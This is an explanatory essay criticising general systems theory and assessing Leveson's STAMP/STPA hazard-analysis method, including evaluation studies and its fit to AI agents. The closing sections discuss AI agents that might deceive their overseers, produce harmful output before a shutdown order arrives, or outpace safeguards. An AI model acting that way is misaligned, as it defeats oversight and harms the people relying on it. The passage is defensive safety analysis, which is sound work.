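# Criticisms of general systems theory and the limits of its use in AI safety

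## What did general systems theory claim, and why did critics call it empty?

General systems theory (GST) is a programme for finding principles that hold for all systems, whatever they are made of. The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1901–1972) first presented it in 1937, at a philosophy seminar in Chicago. He recalled in *General System Theory* (1968) that theory had a bad reputation in biology at the time, and he kept his drafts in a drawer until after the Second World War. By the late 1960s the programme had a learned society, a yearbook and a following in psychiatry, sociology and management. At a 1967 meeting of American psychiatrists in Detroit, a session on GST filled a room for 1,500 people and left hundreds standing. The programme also had critics, who thought it trivial or meaningless.

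The theory's ideas reached AI safety through engineering. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew on them for STAMP, a model of accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints (conditions a system's behaviour must meet to avoid losses). Researchers now apply STAMP to AI.

### Bertalanffy's programme

Bertalanffy defined a system as a complex of interacting elements. By his account, elements interact if they behave differently in one set of relations than in another. Three charged conductors joined by wires meet this condition because the charge on each depends on the whole arrangement, but a heap of bricks does not, because it is just the sum of its bricks.

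An open system, such as a living cell or a flame, exchanges matter with its surroundings, while a closed system, such as a sealed reaction vessel, does not. The distinction mattered to Bertalanffy because the physics he had learned dealt with closed systems, which tend towards disorder, and living things seemed to break that rule. He argued that an organism can keep or even increase its order without violating the second law of thermodynamics because it takes in energy-rich molecules from outside.

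Two more terms recur in this literature. An emergent property is one that a whole has but none of its parts has alone. It depends on how the parts interact. Equifinality means reaching the same final state from different starting points or by different routes. For example, a whole sea-urchin egg and half of a divided one both grow into a normal animal.

The programme's central idea was isomorphism, the appearance of the same formal structure, such as an equation, in different fields. For example, the equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra wrote for competing species recur in chemistry and economics. Bertalanffy thought this was no accident. If different things obey the same law because they are all systems, then a science of systems should be able to state that law once for every field. He expected this science to be a formal discipline that many sciences would apply to organised wholes,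 much as they apply probability theory to chance events. He thought it would save researchers from rediscovering what was already known in other fields, bring exact laws to biology and the social sciences, and unify science without reducing it all to physics. He also expected it to guard against loose analogies, though critics later accused it of relying on them.

### Everything is a system

In 1956 the philosopher Roger Buck complained that nobody could name a thing, or a collection of things, that would not count as a system. Calling something a system therefore doesn't distinguish it from anything else. Buck was writing about a version of the theory for the behavioural sciences, but his objection also applies to Bertalanffy's version.

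Taken literally, Bertalanffy's definition does exclude heaps, but whether a thing is a heap depends on what one wants to know. Bertalanffy wrote that taking things apart works when interactions are absent or "weak enough to be neglected for certain research purposes". The bricks at the bottom of a pile bear the weight of those above, so an engineer worried about collapse has to treat the pile as a system, while a builder counting stock does not. The definition therefore identifies questions whose answers depend on interactions, which is useful, but it doesn't identify a class of objects with laws of their own.

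Some of the theory's supporters accepted the charge of emptiness and tried to present it as a strength. In *General systems research*, a survey that opened a volume of the field's yearbook, Gaines (1979) proposed that a system is whatever someone distinguishes as a system. He pointed out that calling something a system therefore makes it one, while calling an animal a rabbit does not make it a rabbit. On his definition, someone who separates the words on a page that contain the letter "e" from those that don't has created a system to study. Gaines thought this generality was useful when finer distinctions only hide a general truth under jargon, and harmful when the distinctions matter to the subject. He did not say who decides which of these applies. Krippendorff, a communication scholar, similarly thought that arguing over what a system is was unproductive, and that people should ask which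 criteria they want to use.

This is a sensible way to keep the word "system", but it weakens the theory a great deal. If something is a system because somebody decides to treat it as one, we can infer nothing about its behaviour from its being a system, and Bertalanffy's theory depended on such inferences.

### One equation, many causes

His showpiece was growth. Let Q be the amount of something, and suppose that its rate of change depends only on how much of it there already is. Bertalanffy expanded that unknown dependence as a power series:

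dQ/dt = aQ + bQ² + …

The series has no constant term because the quantity cannot grow from zero. With only the first term, the quantity grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals (or halving, if a is negative). With two terms, a positive and b negative, it follows the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, then bends over and levels off at −a/b.

Bertalanffy's examples of exponential growth were bacteria, money at compound interest and publications on the fruit fly *Drosophila*, with radioactive decay as the case where a is negative. His examples of the logistic curve were chemical reactions that speed themselves up, human populations with limited resources, and railways, where existing lines bring traffic and industry that create demand for more lines until the country has enough. He said plainly that the causal mechanisms are completely different. But the law could be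 derived in a purely formal way, without looking at those mechanisms, and he took this to show that a general system theory exists.

It can just as well show that bacteria and journal articles need no deep kinship to follow the same growth law. Almost any smooth curve looks straight close up, so almost anything that grows only from what is already there will start out roughly exponential. The logistic case is weaker still. Dropping the later terms of the series is safe while Q is small, but near the ceiling the second term is as large as the first, and nothing in the definition of a system guarantees that the third is negligible. Other S-shaped curves were available, including the Gompertz function, which Bertalanffy mentioned a few pages later. Showing that a population follows the logistic curve takes evidence from that population.

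The shared equation also doesn't help much with deciding what to do. A bacterial colony and the number of published papers might grow along curves of the same form, but nobody could tell from the curves that an antibiotic will stop the colony's growth or that a cut in research grants may slow publication.

In a 1951 symposium on Bertalanffy's theory, the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that noticing that two fields have laws of the same form does not deepen our understanding of either. Understanding comes from bringing phenomena under laws, and only empirical work in each field can establish that a law applies there.

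Bertalanffy's replies to this sort of objection are better than his critics' summaries suggest, though they give away a good deal. He sorted comparisons between fields into three grades:

- An analogy is a surface likeness where both the causes and the laws differ, as when people compared a growing plant to a growing crystal. He called analogies scientifically worthless.
- A homology has different causes but laws of identical form. Physicists once treated heat as a flowing substance. No such substance exists, and the equations came out right anyway.
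- An explanation states the specific conditions and laws that hold for a particular object or class of objects.

Bertalanffy placed isomorphisms in the middle grade, so he agreed that a shared equation is not yet an explanation and does not show a shared cause. Inferring a common mechanism from a common curve therefore breaks his rule. He claimed only that a shared equation can supply a model worth trying, and the heat example supports this claim.

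He was less careful when he answered the complaint that isomorphism is just analogy. He said that the law of gravitation likewise covers Newton's apple, the planets and the tides, although these have little else in common. But the same force acts on all three, while bacteria and publications share no such cause. He also gave three reasons why isomorphisms occur. The first was that scientists have only a small stock of simple equations and so reuse them, the second that the world is orderly enough for simple equations to fit, and the third that the things concerned really are systems. The first two would produce plenty of isomorphisms without the third.

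Critics also called GST trivial because mathematics applies to all sorts of things, just as two plus two makes four for apples and galaxies alike. Bertalanffy replied that GST posed new problems rather than applying familiar formulas. These problems involve a large but limited number of elements in strong interaction, and they require new mathematics. His reply describes the problems fairly, but the objection was about the results.

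### What would count against it?

A theory that rules nothing out is uninformative, because it would be true whatever happened. Bertalanffy's general mathematical definition of a system is a set of equations in which the rate of change of each quantity is some function of all the quantities. He showed that even two quantities may settle smoothly into a steady state, spiral into one, circle around one indefinitely, or have no steady state at all. It is hard to think of an observation that would contradict a theory that allows all of these outcomes.

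The equations become testable once someone specifies the functions and measures the coefficients. They then rule out nearly every outcome, and a single season's data can refute them. Bertalanffy knew this, and he used "explanation" to mean replacing general functions with specific ones. In the meantime he offered what the economist Friedrich Hayek had called "explanation in principle". He observed that economics professors can explain markets in principle but are mostly not millionaires. Such an explanation becomes a theory like those of physics only "if and when" someone can insert the parameters.

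Bertalanffy applied the standard least strictly to history. Oswald Spengler and Arnold Toynbee had described civilisations as rising and decaying in something like a life cycle. Bertalanffy held that these cyclical models pass the most important test of a scientific theory because their gloomy forecasts had come true to a disquieting extent, and he added the novels *Brave New World* and *1984* to the list of successful predictions. He then named several things that nobody could have forecast from the life cycles of earlier civilisations, among them the Industrial Revolution, the population explosion and atomic energy, but denied that they refuted the model. He therefore counted successful predictions as support without counting failures as evidence against the model, which is the usual complaint about unfalsifiable theories.

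### Berlinski's attack, and what it hits

The best-known book-length criticism is *On systems analysis* by David Berlinski (1976), who was then teaching philosophy. Berlinski criticized many people, including Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals); Jay Forrester, who built computer simulations of cities and of the world economy; and the Meadows team, who made the forecasts in *The Limits to Growth*. He accused them of misusing the mathematics of the physical sciences in sociology, psychology, political science and management, and he wrote the book to defend mathematics from this misuse.

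Berlinski divided the book into three parts, on general systems theory, dynamical systems and mathematical systems theory, and only the first is about Bertalanffy's kind of programme. Later readers often cite the book as a refutation of systems thinking as a whole, but the complaint that there is no general theory behind the talk of systems applies only to the subject of the first part. The complaint against Forrester and the Meadows team is different. If a simulation of a city forecasts badly, the fault lies in its equations or its data, and we learn nothing about whether systems in general have laws. A simulation that forecasts well does not support GST either, and neither does the success of control theory in keeping aircraft stable, because control theory does not depend on Bertalanffy's work.

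Even criticism of Wiener's cybernetics may not apply to GST. Drack and Pouvreau, historians of Bertalanffy's work, note that people have long confused his theory with cybernetics. Bertalanffy himself complained about this confusion, and treated self-regulating machines as one special kind of system.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi criticises general systems theory (GST) and separates it from related work in *General Systems Theory* (1997), an entry in his online notebooks that he has revised several times since. He calls GST an offshoot of cybernetics with far less to recommend it, though Bertalanffy, who dated his idea to before the war, would have disputed that origin. Shalizi also wonders why a general theory of systems sounds more respectable than a "theory of things in general". He warns readers not to confuse GST with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over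 time, and says he has seen philosophers do so. In notes added in December 2024, he distinguished four strands that had become mixed together in the 1960s and 1970s: control engineering and related fields, the building of large information systems for NASA and the Pentagon, attempts by people from those trades to solve social problems, and vague philosophising. He says his complaint in the 1990s was about the philosophising.

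Shalizi also thinks less of Berlinski's book than he once did. He still thinks some of its criticisms are fully deserved, but others now seem to him unfair or based on misunderstandings of the people Berlinski criticised, although he remembers the worst of these as tangents from the main attack. He would no longer give a student the book without rereading it first. Part of his unease comes from Berlinski's later advocacy of intelligent design, which he takes as a bad sign about Berlinski's scientific judgement. That is a reason to check the arguments, but hardly a reason to reject them. The charges about definition, causes and testability stand without Berlinski, since Buck and Hempel had already made much of the case.

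Robert Lilienfeld criticised systems theory on political grounds in *The Rise of Systems Theory* (1978). He argued that it had succeeded on limited technical problems, failed on complex social ones, and survived as an ideology that favours bureaucrats and experts and has no good way to deal with people who want different things. The suspicion persisted, and in the review essay *Quo Vadis, Systems Thought?* Huchingson reports a widespread image of the field as a programme for an elite of experts to reorganise society. Gaines replied to Lilienfeld that every framework for gaining knowledge carries values it cannot itself justify, usually without anyone having hidden them on purpose. Bertalanffy had himself warned that the systems movement could make people into cogs, and hoped that people would learn the opposite lesson from a theory of organisation. Lilienfeld's charge concerns who uses systems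 ideas and for what purpose, so it does little to settle whether the theory is empty.

### A programme, and how to judge it

The remaining defence, probably the best, is that GST was never a finished theory and it is unfair to fault it for not being one. Its founders gave some grounds for this. The Society for General System Theory soon changed its name to the less ambitious Society for General Systems Research, and its stated aims were activities: looking for isomorphisms, helping useful models move between fields, encouraging theory where there was none, cutting duplicated effort, and getting specialists to talk to each other. Gaines (1978), in *Progress in General Systems Research*, went further and held that a systems approach unites the field and that no general theory, "real or imagined", is required.

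Treating GST as an approach answers the demand for falsifiable laws, since an approach makes no predictions, but it runs into another version of Buck's objection. Gaines found the systems approach throughout modern science, including in work by people who deny that GST has any relevance. He counted the molecular biologist Jacques Monod as a model practitioner, although Monod had said that a general systems theory was impossible or, if it existed, meaningless. He even included Plato's *Republic*. If good science of any kind counts as the systems approach, nobody can say what the approach added. Gaines admitted that this freedom to range so widely invites superficial work and overstretched analogies, and that the literature was full of both.

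Bertalanffy accepted that a research programme has to produce results, and wrote that the justification for the new outlook must lie in "specific achievements which would not have been obtained without the new theory". In 1968 he admitted that information theory had few applications outside its original technical field, that the applications of game theory were meagre, and that it was hard to avoid both triviality and mistaking new words for explanations.

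We can apply his standard to single words as well as to whole theories. When someone calls a thing an open system, or its behaviour emergent, we can ask what the term lets us predict or do that plainer words would not.

Some of Bertalanffy's own examples give surprising results that biologists can check. Volterra's equations imply that competing for the same resources can be deadlier than being hunted. The slower-growing of two competitors eventually dies out, while predator and prey populations rise and fall in cycles. Bertalanffy added that this result might have implications for sociology, but the example offers no similar insight there. Someone would first have to show that firms or nations meet Volterra's assumptions, and that work would belong to economics rather than general systems theory.

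Fisheries are an even better example. In 1957 Raymond Beverton and Sidney Holt built a model of fish stocks from the arrival of young fish, growth, capture and natural death, using growth equations from Bertalanffy's own work in biology. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted the model for routine use. It is a real achievement, and Bertalanffy credited it to the systems approach. But its forecasts come from the growth equations and the data on fish, and they would be no worse if nobody had called the stock a system.

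The question covers what an idea helps people do as well as what it helps them predict, so a systems idea can be useful without a law behind it. For example, researchers can test whether engineers who draw a diagram of who controls what find hazards that their colleagues miss. If they do, the idea is useful.

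## How does STAMP work, and how well has it done in tests?

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, although the plant's protection devices had worked as designed. Workers had just replaced the reactor's catalyst pellets and were warming the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene to restart the plant. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets, producing gas and raising the pressure. Meanwhile, the liquid level in a separation vessel passed its limit, so an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, which burned off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare. Closing the line also trapped the gas. The operators kept heating the reactor, the pressure rose too fast for the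 relief devices, and the reactor burst.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, uses the Moerdijk explosion to explain STAMP. Nothing broke before the vessels did, so asking which part failed explains little. Leveson asks which safety constraints were not enforced, and why. The obvious one at Moerdijk is that the pressure must stay below what the reactor can hold.

### The control loop

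STAMP is built on a feedback loop like the one in a thermostat. A controller sends commands, called control actions, to the thing it controls and gets feedback about the result. It chooses its commands using a process model, its internal picture of that thing's state. The controller can be a program, a person or an organisation.

A control loop can cause an accident even when no part of it is broken. The controller may make a bad decision, or it may make a sensible decision based on a process model that doesn't match reality. The model may have been wrong from the start, or the feedback may have been wrong, late or missing.

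The Moerdijk operators had the wrong process model. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a startup. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to reveal the hotspots inside it, and nothing showed the operators how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat. This would have been reasonable if they had been right about the reactor's state.

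Loops also stack, and a diagram of the whole stack is called a control structure. Managers control operators through training and work instructions, and governments control companies through inspection. At Moerdijk, the operators had written the startup instructions without the necessary experience, and no safety specialist had reviewed them. Inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right documents. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, though no explosions. Leveson could not tell from the accident report whether Moerdijk's designers knew about them.

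Leveson's study of Moerdijk used CAST, the version of the method for investigating accidents. STPA, the version for preventing them, has four steps. With hindsight, we can try them on the same plant:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss might be a death, and a hazard might be reactor pressure above the safe limit.
2. Draw the control structure, including the operators, the automatic systems, the managers and the regulator.
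3. Look for unsafe control actions. For each command, the team asks whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. One entry might be "the protection system shuts the gas line while gas is forming".
4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about. Here, a high liquid level could trigger the shutdown during a reaction that nobody expected.

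Analysts can write down the entry in step 3 without knowing about the catalyst, but taking it seriously is harder. The designers thought a runaway reaction was impossible, and analysts who shared that belief could have crossed the entry out. STPA can prompt a team to ask what happens if gas forms while the line is shut, but somebody still has to know the chemistry to answer.

### What STAMP takes from systems theory

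Leveson and Thomas (2018) say in their STPA handbook that the method rests on systems theory. From that theory they take the idea that safety is an emergent property, so engineers have to study the whole system. They also list the conditions under which engineers can validly study the parts one by one. For instance, each part must behave the same alone as it does in the whole, and there must be no feedback loops. Older hazard analysis methods assume that these conditions hold.

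The handbook describes many cases in which no component failed. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled the cars when they travelled by ferry, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

This is close to Bertalanffy's point that studying parts separately works when their interactions are weak. But STPA's procedure comes from control engineering, and Leveson and Thomas say their diagram is a standard feedback control loop. Deleting the word "emergent" from their handbook would not change the four steps. STPA doesn't need general laws of systems, so Berlinski's charge of emptiness does little to undermine it, and good results for STPA would not vindicate GST.

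STAMP does resemble Bertalanffy's programme in one respect, because it uses the same loop to describe valves, pilots and government departments. Only evidence about pilots and departments can show whether the loop fits them.

### Do STPA teams find more?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, their method, STPA, found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. Their footnote cites presentations at MIT's own STAMP workshops.

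The comparison that Leveson rates most highly was done at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team had analysed its carbon dioxide removal system with HAZOP, a method in which engineers look for deviations from the intended design, such as no flow in a pipe. The team produced 436 actions but missed that a valve supplying seal gas had to close when another unit, the methanator, shut down. This gap later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team then applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before the plant opened and without knowing about the fire. It identified the causes of the fire and the right corrections with less than half the people and time.

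This result is impressive, but it comes from a single plant where the HAZOP team had already missed something, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA on the fire. Leveson also doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team made or how many were unnecessary, so we can't tell how many false alarms it raised. The study may not be independent either. Its entry in Leveson's reference list is garbled, but it seems to include John Thomas, her co-author on the handbook.

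Thomas also led two favourable studies with regulators. In *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021), 59 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took part in seminars and workshops and found real design flaws that teams using older methods had overlooked. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports much the same for about 20 experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration and others from agencies abroad. The flaws are good evidence that newcomers can benefit from STPA. The broader conclusions, such as that wider use would improve aviation safety, come from surveys of people who had just taken the training. Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice,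 but the causes of the aircraft's crashes were already well known when they were asked.

An experiment with 21 students gives a more modest result. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided the students into three groups, and each group used three techniques, each on a different system (a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system). The techniques were STPA, fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works forwards from each part that might fail. STPA had the highest "recall", at 0.44, compared with 0.33 for FMEA and 0.23 for fault trees. It was also the slowest, averaging 116 minutes against 94 and 88 for the other two, which doesn't fit the handbook's claim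 about cost, at least for beginners.

The recall scores are easy to misread because each is a technique's share of all the safety requirements that the students wrote down, which is why the scores add up to one. Nobody knew how many requirements there were to find, so a group could raise its score by writing a longer list. Each group merged its work into one list per task, so the comparison is based on nine lists.

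*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) checked the results of four methods against a benchmark analysis. STPA ranked first, with the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But the workplace was hypothetical, and only one analyst used each method, so STPA's ranking may reflect its analyst's skill. The University of York's *Practical guidance* on healthcare robots calls this the "evaluator effect" and warns that no comparison of such methods is free of confounding factors.

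### Do analysts agree with each other?

If two competent people apply the same method to the same system and get different answers, at least one of them has missed something or added something. Researchers test for this by measuring reliability, which is how well analysts agree with each other or with their own earlier work, and validity, which is how well they agree with an outside standard, usually an analysis by experts.

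*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other systems-based methods. The analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods, with no significant differences between them. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared CAST with two other methods. Analyses made with each of the three methods agreed moderately with an expert analysis, and the researchers did not consider this level of agreement satisfactory.

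The most detailed figures come from *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023). Thirty safety professionals and researchers analysed the 2018 collision in Arizona in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian, and did it again four weeks later. They used CAST and two rivals. AcciMap is a chart of contributing factors at every level from equipment to government, with lines for the links between them, and AcciNet is a newer method based on a network of tasks. The researchers scored agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

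MCC = (H × C − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)]

To compare two analyses, the researchers treated one as a prediction of the other. H counts the hits, or choices that both analyses contain, and C counts the options that neither contains. F counts the false alarms, which appear only in the predicting analysis, and M counts the misses, which appear only in the other. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

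| | CAST | AcciMap | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same analyst, four weeks apart (MCC) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Different analysts (MCC) | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Different analysts, first task (hit rate) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Different analysts, second task (hit rate) | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

CAST did best on agreement between analysts, which the researchers measured for 10 of the 30. But most of its lead over AcciMap comes from the second task, which differed between the two methods. In the first task, analysts using either method placed factors from a list onto a ready-made framework, and agreement was about the same for both. In the second, CAST users sorted each factor into a fixed set of control and feedback failures, while AcciMap users drew links among 37 factors, which leaves far more room to disagree.

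The experiment also left out much of the hard work, because the researchers supplied the causes of the crash and a finished control structure. They accept that agreement would have been lower if analysts had drawn their own. But only two of the 30 analysts rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high before a short training session, so specialists might do better. No method reached the hit rate of 0.8 that the researchers had set as acceptable.

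Published analyses of real accidents avoid the problem of supplied answers. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four studies of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, two using STAMP and two using AcciMap. The causes identified in the two STAMP studies overlapped by 65%, compared with 38% for the two AcciMap studies. Each percentage comes from only one pair of studies, so the difference might be due to the authors as much as the methods.

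The overlap between the two methods was only 8%. This doesn't show which method is right, though Filho and colleagues call it a measure of validity, because the two methods may pick out different causes that are all real. It does suggest that an investigator's choice of method strongly affects what goes into the report. The 65% doesn't measure truth either, because two analysts with the same diagram can overlook the same thing.

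Individual scores may underestimate how well methods meant for teams work. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon tested an alternative to STPA and found that individuals did poorly but their pooled results were much better. Some of the "false alarms" were credible risks missing from the benchmark. However, pooling also combines everyone's mistakes.

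### Risk without probabilities

Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, rather than by how likely and how severe an accident would be. Critics object that people choosing between safety measures need to know about likelihood. Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016) examined this question for STAMP and another systems-based method in *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*. They concluded that both methods may reduce surprises by helping people understand the system, but that decisions about risk also need other methods.

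Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities only make sense for random failures, and that software and people don't fail randomly. A program with a design flaw will do the same wrong thing every time the same situation arises. As an example of a misleading probability, they cite a manufacturer's calculation that its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

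This is a good argument against trusting precise figures for software, but it doesn't remove the need for likelihoods. Even if a flaw always does harm in a certain situation, that situation may come up daily or once a century, and a company that can fix only ten of 400 problems will want to know which ten to fix. Thomas and colleagues describe a more modest role for STPA at the nuclear regulator. The agency asks what can go wrong, what the consequences would be and how likely it is. STPA mainly addresses the first question and links the answers to consequences, and its findings can inform a likelihood estimate from another source.

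### People as controllers

In STAMP, a human operator, like a computer, has a way of choosing actions and a process model. Lorin Hochstein, who works on software outside the safety-critical industries, thought this too simple. In *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020), written after attending MIT's annual workshop, he asked how STAMP would handle people who work around official procedures to get their jobs done, or who are under pressure to produce. He guessed that Leveson would treat a dangerous workaround as a hazard the designer had missed. He worried that workarounds create new control loops the designer doesn't know about.

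Leveson's work answers part of this. Her account of Moerdijk explains the operators' actions without blaming them, and she lists production pressure and complacency among the causes for analysts to look for. The loop works best for people who are confused, as the Moerdijk operators were, because it directs attention to what they could see and believed. It is less helpful with a worker who knows the machine's state and skips a check to finish on time. An analyst can add "production pressure" to the diagram, but must already know from experience how people respond to it. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* likewise notes earlier criticism that CAST's list of failures has an engineering basis, and suggests developing a new list better suited to social systems.

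### Could an accident count against STAMP?

After any accident, an investigator can name a safety constraint that would have prevented it and point out that nobody enforced it. It is hard to imagine an accident that wouldn't fit STAMP, so it can't be refuted as a theory of why accidents happen.

At the workshop, Hochstein asked Leveson and Thomas whether they knew of any accident in a system designed with STPA, and they did not. Both insisted that the method wasn't perfect, but Hochstein worried that they had not yet met a case that revealed its weaknesses. Their answer might mean that STPA works very well, that few such systems had been running for long, or that when one has an accident, people conclude that the analysts did STPA badly.

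STPA can still be tested, because a method can succeed or fail at finding hazards whatever we think of the theory behind it. The handbook's claim that STPA uncovers everything older methods do is easy to test, and the student experiment is some evidence against it. The groups using STPA covered 70% of the types of safety requirement found across all three techniques, so the older techniques found some types that STPA missed.

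Leveson could reply that the students were beginners. She makes this complaint about most published comparisons with HAZOP, where the STPA teams often have less experience than the HAZOP teams. The complaint is fair, but it could excuse any bad result unless someone decides in advance who counts as competent. Thomas and Van Houdt say that STPA teams typically need an experienced facilitator and that success is limited without one. The nuclear regulator's staff wrote that they had no criteria for judging whether an STPA team was competent or its results were good.

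A better test would repeat the fertilizer comparison at many plants, chosen before anyone knows which will have accidents. The teams would be equal in size and experience, and the researchers would count false alarms as well as hits.

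## Do hierarchical control models fit learned AI components?

Engineers write down what a valve controller should do before they build it. Nobody can do the same for a learned component such as a large language model (LLM). Its developers train it on vast amounts of text, then on examples of good and bad behaviour, and find out what it can do by trying it. Few safety-critical systems contained learned components when Leveson published STAMP in 2004.

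It is easy to include an LLM in a diagram of a control structure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) does this for a generic AI company whose engineers write software with an AI agent (an LLM that can run commands and edit files). In the diagram, the agent controls the company's code, engineers give the agent tasks and permissions, and a safety team can shut the agent down.

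The difficulty comes afterwards, because the analysis relies on five assumptions:

- Someone can state the safety constraint.
- Analysts can describe how each controller makes decisions and what its process model contains.
- Feedback shows the true state of the controlled part.
- The control structure stays the same while people analyse it.
- The controlled part does not act on its controllers.

### Studies that needed few changes

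Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems: a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns from rewards how much insulin to give, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. STPA's four steps worked with a few adaptations. The researchers widened the list of losses to include poor performance and social harms such as lost privacy, and used published lists of AI harms to identify losses. They suggested places to draw the system's boundary, such as around data collection, model development or everyday use. They also sorted unsafe control actions into malfunctions, bad design or misuse, and failures of communication.

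Some of their most useful findings were about people. The teams that build image generators often have no way to report problems to the people who assembled the training data. Drawing the sepsis diagram led the researchers to ask whether doctors are allowed to ignore the alarm. The software controls the doctor if hospital rules require doctors to act on the alarm.

Other applications have had similar results. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, mention that Jatho and colleagues used STPA on a system that monitors drug prescriptions and on face recognition in criminal justice, and found new social hazards in both. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, analysed a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With an LLM's help, they listed 1,159 hazards and merged them into 50. To illustrate,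 they designed safeguards for three: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. The list also included recommending trails in dangerous conditions, which could get someone killed.

These studies show that people can apply STPA to AI, but not that it works better than other methods, because neither Rismani and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues tried another method on the same systems. Their systems were also easy cases. None of the three that Rismani and colleagues studied was an agent. The LLM that Hong and colleagues studied only recommended trails, and other software could check its answers, so it was sensible to treat it as an unreliable part.

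### Stating the constraint

At Moerdijk the constraint was a pressure limit, which can be checked with a gauge. Some constraints on AI agents are nearly as easy to check. One is that a person must approve any code written by an agent before it enters the shared codebase, and a log can show whether people kept to it. Carlucci and colleagues list a harder one to check, that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. Checking it means measuring what the model can do, and tests can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for.

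"Do not deceive" is harder still. A false statement might be a mistake, a guess, or a line in a story the user asked for. Calling it deception is a claim about what the model represented as true and what it was trying to bring about, and researchers have no agreed way to measure either. Engineers can substitute a checkable rule such as "the agent's list of changed files must match the log". This is useful, but the agent could list the files accurately and still give a misleading account of why it changed them.

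Much simpler tasks pose a similar problem. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to formally specify that an image contains a car.

### Describing the controller

A learned component's training data is a kind of specification. The National Academies say this specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers have to hope that the component fills the gaps sensibly. One image classifier, for example, learned to tell bears from dogs partly by using snow in the background. Rismani and colleagues argue that developers choose a model's architecture and data but don't control what it learns.

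This causes the most trouble in the last step of STPA, where analysts work out why a controller might give an unsafe command. In a conventional program, they can trace the command to a line of code or a wrong value. For an LLM, they can write "the model mistook the live server for the test server", a plausible explanation that may suggest a safeguard, such as labelling the servers better. But they can't tell from this what to fix in the training, or whether the model would make the same mistake with different labels.

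### People are opaque too

The best reply is that STPA has always included controllers that nobody can look inside. Leveson could explain the Moerdijk operators' decisions without a theory of their brains. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* that people and AI models both run on large, inscrutable neural networks, and that both can deceive. Analysts have also applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than the executive.

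Randomness isn't much of an obstacle either. LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. But whether a command would be dangerous in a given situation doesn't depend on how often the controller gives it. Randomness even weakens Leveson and Thomas's case against probabilities, because an LLM may not repeat its mistake when the same situation recurs. Testers can therefore repeat a request a thousand times and count the failures, though they learn little from the count about requests unlike the ones they tried.

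This reply works as long as the constraint concerns something outside the controller. Leveson didn't need to know what the operators privately intended, because the constraint was on the pressure in a vessel. But the constraint "do not deceive" applies to something inside the component, which nobody can inspect. Employers forbid deception without being able to measure it, but they have references, interviews, dismissal, the courts and long experience of how people lie. It isn't obvious how much of this carries over to an LLM.

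Barrett and colleagues accept that the comparison has limits. They say AI may differ from people in its speed, in how hard it pursues a goal and in how far it can scale up deception. Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses, whereas employees have different ones and may catch what their colleagues miss.

### A halt that comes too late

In one of Carlucci and colleagues' examples, the safety team orders an agent to stop after it has produced harmful output. Nothing has broken and the command is correct, but it comes too late. The possible causes they give include slow internal procedures and late feedback.

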